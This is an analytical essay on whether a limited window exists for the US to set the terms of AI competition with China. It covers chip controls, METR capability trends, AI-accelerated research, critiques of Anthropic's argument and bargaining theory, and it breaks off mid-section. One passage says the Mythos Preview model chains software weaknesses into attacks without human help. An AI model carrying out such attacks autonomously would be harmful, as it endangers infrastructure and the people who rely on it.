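# Is there a limited window for setting the terms of AI competition between states?

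## What the claim about limited time says

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models, published *2028*, a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. Its opening lines say there is "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". The paper's claim is that governments can still use policy to set the terms on which the two countries compete over AI, including who may buy the best chips, whose rules apply and who works with whom. Later, it argues, they will be unable to do this or will find it much harder, because AI progress is accelerating and the countries that build the strongest systems will shape the rules for everyone else.

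Anthropic gave no date for the end of the period. It came closest when it said that decisions made in 2026 would determine the future of "transformative" AI, which it expects by 2028. The term means AI powerful enough to remake economies and the military balance. Elsewhere, Anthropic made the much weaker claim that the window of opportunity "will not necessarily remain open for long".

A window here means a period in which a state can get terms that it could not get later, or could get only by giving up much more. A government may have good reason to hurry even when there is no window, because delay does harm. Showing that a window exists requires comparing what a state can get now with what it could get later.

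### Compute, leads and controls

Compute means the advanced chips, and the processing they supply, that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because the trained parameters are public. Export controls are laws that forbid companies to send listed goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The United States uses them to keep the most capable AI chips out of China.

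A country's lead is the number of months between the release of its best models and the release of another country's models of equal ability. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, and by seven on average. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model so far, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in those tests than its developer's own report had suggested.

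Such figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Arguments about limited time concern the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure; estimates of it depend on guesses about future chips, talent and how much AI itself will help research. Gaps in months are also hard to compare, because seven months contain more progress when models improve faster. And a national lead does not keep a capability within one country for long if open-weight developers soon reproduce it. Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

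### Three claims under one word

Writers on AI policy use "window" for at least three different claims, and treating evidence for one as evidence for another causes much confusion.

Anthropic claims that a leading state can make its lead durable, but only if it acts now. The company thinks that tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. There is some tension in claiming that the lead could vanish without new laws but would last once they pass. Anthropic answers that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments and better models then help to build their successors.

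The rules claim is that states can shape rules, standards and alliances only before these become hard to change. It relies on the idea of lock-in, in which an early choice persists because switching has become too difficult. *The Closing Window to Win* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, made a similar argument a year before Anthropic did. The think tank considered it possible, perhaps likely, that Chinese firms would one day make AI chips in competitive volume, so it argued that the United States should use the time before then to "durably embed" its AI in other countries. It also wanted to widen the American lead, but it urged haste because it expected the hardware advantage to end, and it expected the sales and agreements America made before then to outlast that advantage.

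The restraint claim is that governments can still restrain AI development but may lose the means to do so. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines how that might happen, for instance through the spread of chips to places where no one can count them. Barnett asks governments only to keep the option of restraint in case they want it later. This window is open to governments in general, whether or not anyone is ahead, and it closes as the technology advances, no matter who advances it.

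Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If the United States stayed two years ahead until 2040 because of laws it passed in 2026, the lead claim would be true. But other countries might still rewrite their rules every few years, and Washington could get in 2035 whatever it failed to get in 2026. Restraint might even be easy, since one government would be able to control most of the world's AI chips. If China instead caught up in 2028 despite every American law, the lead claim would be false. The rules claim could still be true, because ministries and companies that had built their systems on American chips and software might keep them if switching cost too much. And if anyone could train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, governments would have lost the means of restraint, whether one country was ahead or several were level.

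Acting on one claim can also make it harder to act on another. Selling American hardware all over the world helps embed it, but Barnett lists the wide spread of hardware as one way governments lose the power to impose restraint. The conflict is less serious if the hardware goes to a few large data centres abroad, which are fairly easy to monitor, than if it goes to many small ones.

It is still possible to hold two of the claims at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that each side can verify the other's compliance. Amodei wants to do this without giving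 up the American lead. The size of that lead in effect limits how much the companies can slow down, so the two aims are compatible only while some lead remains.

An earlier essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses "window" in yet another sense, to mean a period of political attention. It describes a "window of opportunity" that had just opened because visible risks and a public backlash had made politicians unusually willing to act. That window could close while every technical and diplomatic option stayed open. The essay also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei uses it to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws, since in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew well enough what to regulate. A state that wants to set terms faces the same difficulty. It may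 have the most power before it knows which terms are worth having, in which case only part of the window is usable.

### What there is to set

The "conditions" in Anthropic's sentence are of four kinds. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that build AI according to shared values, and the proposal offers an example of each kind.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not a treaty records it. Amodei would have every member of the coalition reject the use of AI for mass repression. Compute access means who can get chips and the machines that make them. Members would share both freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or lets different people test them in the same way. The example here is compatible safety standards, which would let a company satisfy several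 governments with the same tests, such as tests of whether its AI helps with biological weapons. The coalition itself is an alliance, which would offer its members enough to attract other countries. China is building something similar. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization and pledged 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries.

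The four differ in whose agreement they require. A state that controls the supply of chips can cut off a rival without the rival's agreement, although the United States depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for much of that supply. A norm that binds China requires China's agreement. A standard requires the agreement of the companies and governments that would use it, and they may prefer someone else's standard. A large lead in AI therefore does not help equally with all four, and a state might succeed with compute but fail with the other three.

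### Five questions for every case

People have made similar claims about earlier technologies, and the choice of precedent matters a good deal. Amodei complains that policymakers have learned from the internet and telecommunications to see a new technology as a matter of trade, in which the aim is to spread one's own products. Amodei thinks nuclear weapons the closer comparison, as something that changed all strategy around them. To compare either precedent with the present attempts over chips, alliances, standards and agreements, one has to ask the same things of each:

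1. What advantage did the state, or group of states, hold?
2. What did people at the time expect to end it, and when did it end?
3. What terms did the holder seek?
4. Did it obtain them, and did they last?
5. Did a later chance come?

The second question has two parts because forecasts of how long an advantage will last can be wrong in either direction. A monopoly may end years before its holder expects, or an advantage may persist when everyone expects it to end. The fourth separates getting an agreement signed from making it last, since an agreement can lapse soon after it is signed. The fifth matters most. If the holder could have had much the same terms ten years later by giving up much the same in return, there was no window, however urgent the matter looked to those involved. For attempts that began only in the 2020s, any answer to the last two questions is provisional.

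### The Chinese objection to a race

People who say the window is closing usually also describe AI competition as a race. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins." Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and sees a continuing contest for advantage instead. Many Chinese commentators reject the race framing altogether.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has set out the reasons most fully. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao writes that AI development is interconnected, because supply chains, researchers and open-source code cross borders and even the most advanced systems build on work from many countries. Treating one side's gain as the other's loss undermines what makes this progress possible. A race also rewards speed, so developers disclose less and cooperation on safety becomes a lower priority. And it feeds mistrust, so that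 each government takes the other's precautions for hostile moves. Xiao considers this last effect particularly dangerous because an AI system that malfunctions can look like an attack and leave little time to find out which it was. Xiao does not deny that the two countries compete, but wants them to separate the governance of shared risks from the competition over capabilities.

Others object to what an early settlement would do to China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Anthropic also uses "lock in" to describe what it hopes to achieve. Xin's objection is about fairness, so it would stand even if Washington fully succeeded. Xiao's point about interconnection concerns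 whether Washington can succeed, since a lead will be hard to maintain if people and ideas keep crossing borders, regardless of chip laws.

Both sides of this argument have commercial and political interests at stake. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) points out that Anthropic charges far more than DeepSeek and would profit from restrictions on cheap rivals. This is true, but it does not show that Anthropic is wrong. Anthropic, in turn, suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile in order to get them lifted.

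The framing may also change the competition it describes. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared what American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. R1 was trained on less powerful Nvidia chips, built for sale in China under American export controls. American officials took its success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that they had failed. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race is used to justify spending and restrictions, which politicians then cite as evidence of the race. A belief that time is short could work the same way, with each side hurrying because it expects the other to.

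Chinese opinion varies, though. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reported that Huang Ping, a policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, calls the contest a "knockout game" that threatens China's technological sovereignty. A DeepSeek engineer, in a blog post translated in Irene Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, dislikes the "cruel arms race" but sees no choice except to join it. Policymakers in Beijing may have a different goal from the American companies. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, said they aim to put AI to work across the economy rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

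That leaves a practical difficulty for anyone in Washington who wants both a lead over China and an agreement with it, because the terms the United States imposes alone may make it harder to get China to agree to others. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a question that Beijing is bound to ask: if the United States wants Chinese cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to compute, what would that cooperation look like?

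## Anthropic's 2026 argument for locking in a lead by 2028

Anthropic would answer Lee that the American lead has to come first. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it thinks these talks will achieve the most while the United States is far ahead, because a large lead would give Washington bargaining power. This claim is the last step in an argument that starts with chips.

### From chips to rules

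The company argues that AI models have improved for more than a decade mostly because developers used more compute to train them. Compute also limits how many people can use a model, since every answer requires it. China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but it lacks chips and the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic thinks no amount of talent can make up for that.

The second step is that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments and so more improvements in training methods. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei calls such improvements compute multipliers. With a multiplier of two, a company can get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei says companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model, so DeepSeek's cheap and efficient models were no reason to let China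 have more chips. Once AI models do much of the research, a company with more chips can also run more of these AI researchers.

Anthropic says the American lead is not already large because Chinese developers have two ways around the controls. They smuggle American chips or rent them in data centres abroad, and they distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. If governments closed off both, Anthropic says, it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company does not show how it arrived at those numbers.

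With that lead, an ability that American models gained in 2028 would reach China only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the interval to decide on rules and norms. Governments would therefore have a window of 12 to 24 months after an American company gained an ability to agree on a rule before China had it too, and they would get another window with each new ability for as long as the lead lasted. Anthropic also expects the lead to attract more allies, whose business and support would extend it, and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

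The record so far gives the second step little support. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and in 2026 the American government's testers put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Amodei had also written that several companies could build good reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, only because the method was new, and that this would soon stop being true. But Chinese companies are still only months behind. After more than a year of superior American compute, the gap in months is about the same, though each month now contains more progress. Anthropic can fairly reply that the loopholes stayed open the whole time, but that would mean nobody has yet seen an advantage in compute compound between countries as Anthropic predicts. Following may also be easier than leading, in which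 case a longer lead would give Chinese developers more to copy.

### Two pictures of 2028

Amodei's January 2025 essay already described two possible worlds, depending on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, the United States and China would both have AI that surpassed almost everyone at almost everything, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei was unsure whether their lead would last, but thought it might because AI could help build smarter AI.

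The 2026 paper describes both scenarios. In the first, governments have tightened the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell theirs only to a few autocracies. American cyber defenders use the best models to repair weaknesses before Chinese hackers find them. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up for that gap by getting AI into its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

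Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about who builds the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about who puts them to use at home. Global distribution is about whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world uses. Resilience, which the paper covers only briefly, is a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI disrupts its economy. The company ranks intelligence first, but concedes that China could have less capable models and still take the overall lead by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

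The paper therefore recommends three things to US policymakers. The first is to close the gaps in the chip controls, including those on chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement. The second is to deter distillation, for instance with a law clarifying that it is illegal when developers bypass a company's access rules to do it. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers have less chance to establish themselves abroad.

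All three would help Anthropic's business. The first would hold back its cheapest competitors, the second would protect its product from copying, and the third would give its foreign sales government support. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public since it published the paper, so its investors have a stake in how urgent and powerful its technology appears. In September Amodei did call for slower progress across the industry, which could cost the company money. But in the same essay he again urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. None of this settles whether the argument is sound, but outsiders can check at least one of its premises, the one about speed.

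### What a lead of some months amounts to

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and the best public ones now manage up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks.

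METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of developers' compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened by November.

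If models' time horizons double every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has models with a time horizon 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival's.

| Lead, or length of a negotiation | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Ratio of time horizons | Ratio if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | about 3 | about 2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | about 10 | about 3 |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100 | about 11 |
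| 36 months | 10 | about 1,000 | about 35 |

The average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to a ratio of about four. A 24-month lag would make the ratio about 25 times larger, so Anthropic is asking for a different kind of lead from the one America has had. The last row is more of a problem for diplomats. Suppose two governments open talks when the best models can do a 27-hour task, and sign a treaty three years later. If the trend held, the models would by then manage tasks of about 27,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's full-time work, and the treaty would have to limit systems quite unlike any the negotiators had seen when they began drafting it.

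The doubling time behind these ratios looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than ten per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would shift American and Chinese models alike and leave the ratio intact. A bigger problem is that the same ratio can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI models, and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The gap in ability that a twelve-month lead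 represents therefore depends on how long the tasks are.

The tasks also favour AI models. Developers can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in those two fields. METR has begun to test judgment too. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared projections from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long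 as Google's. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models might do better. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat "27 hours" as a reliable estimate for ordinary office work.

Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure national power, because it leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run, what they cost, whether its military officers trust them, and how they perform when an enemy interferes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination when factories, energy, engineers, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. Anthropic's best reply is the example of its Mythos Preview model, which can find weaknesses in software and chain them together into an attack without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic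 argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before the weaknesses were fixed. A lead of a few months mattered in this case because a single ability had immediate uses. How much a lead matters to a state probably depends more on a few abilities of this kind than on the ratio in the table.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

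The claim that the lead will compound depends on AI doing much of the work of improving AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

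Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how unsure it was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That caution is understandable if time is short, but it leaves the public unable to check METR's guess or the strongest evidence for Anthropic's urgency.

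In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, works out what a doubling of overall progress would imply for researchers' output. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' labour and experiments run on chips. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess is that the increase is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelvefold.

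Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to chips. The paper uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips a company sets aside for research. Doubling the rate of progress takes about three and a half times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want more chips to test their ideas, and after accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself.

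The disagreement weakens Anthropic's argument less than one might expect, because chips matter on either account. The same equation suggests that a Chinese developer with equally good researchers and one-eleventh of the research compute would make software progress at about a third of the American pace. The ratio comes from a study cited by Anthropic, which projects that the United States would have eleven times China's total compute under tighter controls. The calculation leaves out what developers learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, which may be how Chinese developers have kept up so far.

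### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, responded about two weeks after the paper appeared with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI. He compares Anthropic to a church that preaches the end times and questions seven of its assumptions.

The forecast date has moved, but it was roughly two years away both times. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and 16 months later Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028. Ding has heard such forecasts since 2017 and describes artificial general intelligence as "always two years away from being two years away".

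Anthropic writes that an army could put a new AI ability into the field "in weeks, not years", but Ding thinks even a model that arrived on time would take far longer to change the balance of power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used throughout an economy, and finds that they all spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics and less through new weapons. Adoption is slow because people have to reorganise their work. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and they had to redesign their own jobs around directing it. An army would have to make the same kind of change throughout its ranks. If AI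 takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead in 2028 is worth much less, and the side effects of chip controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, have time to appear.

The usual answer is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption, because models can write the software a company needs, plan its reorganisation and train its staff. One reader of the newsletter complained that Ding, apart from a single sentence, dismisses the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A narrower answer serves Anthropic's purposes better. AI need not spread beyond the companies that build it for a lead to compound, and METR's assessment suggests that it is already speeding up research at one of them. An ability such as finding software weaknesses needs to reach only a few cyber units.

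After the progress of late 2026, Ding's joke about the two-year horizon is still a useful warning against deadlines, but it is no longer evidence that progress is slow, because the length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling and research at one leading company has sped up. The evidence on diffusion still holds for whole armies and economies. Fast research inside a laboratory does not show that a navy or a hospital system can reorganise in a year, and AI's weak results on judgment suggest that people will have to supervise its work for some time.

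Ding also objects that two scenarios are too few. Anthropic's paper has four fronts on which either country could come out ahead, which makes 16 combinations, but it describes only one in which nearly everything goes well for America and one in which nearly everything goes badly. It leaves out a world where Chinese models are level with American ones but Chinese companies are slow to use them. Ding considers that quite plausible, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Countries also don't use purely American or purely Chinese AI. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 from which it had removed the censorship. This objection does not depend on how fast AI improves, and nothing that happened in late 2026 weakens it.

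### Would a large lead make AI safer?

Anthropic says that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer AI, and cites a well-known model of such races, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

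If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. It gains from doing so if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, and can choose complete safety once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25, and doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the safety level to 0.5.

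This version of the model supports Anthropic. The sentence that Ding quotes concerns the effect of adding more teams when each knows only its own capability, which raises the danger when capability is low but lowers it when capability is high. That has little bearing on the size of a lead. But the model does show two weaknesses in Anthropic's case. First, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 gives the same safety, 0.5, as a lead of 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8, so measures that lengthen the lead don't improve safety if they make the rivals proportionately more hostile. Second, safety depends on the lead over the nearest rival. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American companies share the frontier, so each would still have close rivals however far back China was. They would need domestic rules, or an agreement among themselves, before a national lead made any of them more careful.

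Such a lead may also be too short. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the years required, the United States would still need an agreement with China even with a 24-month lead.

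### Different races and different clocks

Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, argues that the two countries are running different races. American companies compete to build the most capable models, while Beijing, as Chan told Congress, cares more about putting AI to work across the economy. A lead in model capability does not decide who leads in adoption, and it gives Washington less leverage if Beijing does not much want what America is withholding. Beijing may not achieve the wide adoption it wants, as Ding's figures on cloud computing illustrate. The distinction between the races would also fade if AI took over much of research and engineering, because the country with the best models might then also overtake the other in factories and weapons. Whether and when the two races merge depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters differ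 on that by more than a decade.

At the short end, Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about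 a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produced AI better than any human expert, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts imply very different windows, though they concern different events and so are not exactly comparable. If Todd's extrapolation is right, a three-year negotiation that opened in January 2027 would end about two years after AI had taken over nearly all of Anthropic's research. On Patel's forecast, it would end around the time AI matched the best experts in every field. On Erdil's median, it would end with a decade left, long enough for a first treaty to fail and for governments to try again.

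The forecasts also affect which terms are worth seeking. If Todd or Patel is right, Washington has time mainly for what it can do alone or with a few suppliers, such as restricting chips. A standard or treaty that needs wide agreement will probably come too late to shape the first very powerful systems. If Erdil's median is right, Washington has time for both, but China also has time to build the chip industry that the controls are meant to deny it. A government does not have to choose one forecast. Erdil's 20 per cent is high enough to justify some haste over measures that would be easy to reverse, and the remaining 80 per cent is a good reason to be wary of measures that would be hard to reverse.

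## Why an early advantage might have to be used early

A state that leads in AI has good reasons to wait before it seeks any terms, because it can learn how the technology develops and which terms are worth having. Whether it can safely wait depends on how its position changes in the meantime. Political scientists and economists studied that problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Promises that a stronger rival would break

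War is destructive, so two governments that agree on how one would probably end should be able to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

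Fearon's model runs for infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. In each period a leader and a follower divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, the leader wins with probability *p*₁ now or *p*₂ later, the winner keeps the prize from then on, and each side pays a cost *c*. The leader values the second period at *d* times the first. By fighting at once it can expect *p*₁(1 + *d*) − *c*. If it waits, the most the follower can offer is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. In the second period the follower is stronger and will concede only enough to keep the leader from fighting, which is *p*₂ − *c*. The leader therefore fights now if

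*p*₁(1 + *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*).

When *d* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.8, fighting now is worth 1.5 to the leader. If the leader expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.5, waiting is worth at most 1.4, so it fights. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.7, waiting can be worth 1.6, and the follower can avoid a fight by making large enough concessions.

Neither side has misjudged the other here. The follower would gladly promise the leader a decent share later, and the leader would gladly accept. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the follower became dominant. In Fearon's account, the leader fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack. This is close to Anthropic's worry about living under rules that Beijing has shaped.

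Whether a given decline produces a window depends on how hard the follower would bargain after power has shifted. Fearon lets the rising side make the demands at that point. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) derives a general condition in which the declining side may keep everything its rival could not win by fighting, which in the example is *p*₂ + *c*. Waiting is then worth up to 1.6 even if the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.5, and the leader fights only if it expects a fall below 0.4.

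The speed at which a lead erodes also matters. According to Powell, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between one round and the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the states are patient and the contest goes on indefinitely, today's prize counts for little and quite a small shift is enough. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, bargaining breaks down after a drop in power of about 11 percentage points in a single round. When a lead erodes slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms as they go. In AI, the rounds are long and the technology moves quickly, so far more can change between agreements than in most diplomacy.

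"Fighting" in this argument can mean more than war. Powell finds the same logic in coups, civil wars, and parties that clumsily write a policy into the bureaucracy to protect it from their successors. Each is an inefficient use of power that locks in a share of future benefits. In a contest over technology, the equivalent would be a chip embargo or an alliance that excludes the rival, and the leader would lose sales and cooperation as a result.

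But an embargo may not end the contest, as a war does in the model. Suppose pressing now wins the leader 0.8 of today's prize at a cost of 0.1, but the follower recovers and dictates terms in the second period, leaving the leader 0.4. Pressing then yields 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, less than the 1.4 the leader could get by waiting. The commitment problem justifies haste only if the gains last. The theory is weak on this point even for wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) complain that no existing version meets the historian Geoffrey Blainey's demand that an explanation of war should also explain peace.

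States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that obtains them can use them to build models that strengthen its position in later bargaining. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that such bargaining does not break down if each concession shifts power only slightly. The weaker side then gives way step by step. Bargaining fails when a single concession causes a large shift in power. Whether one more shipment of chips would do so depends on whether there is a level of compute at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, which nobody knows yet.

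States can reduce the pressure to act early. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because this removes the other side's reason to strike. European powers used to do something similar when a state that had won territory let its rivals take some as compensation. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, add that large shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm, which a rival can try to detect and deter. The danger is greatest when the build-up is hidden. Verification is therefore important for AI agreements, because a promise that others can check is one of the few that a state expecting to grow stronger can make believable today.

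### Choices that become expensive to reverse

A leader may also gain by moving early because customers will be harder to win later. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Brian Arthur, 1989) models buyers who arrive one after another and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

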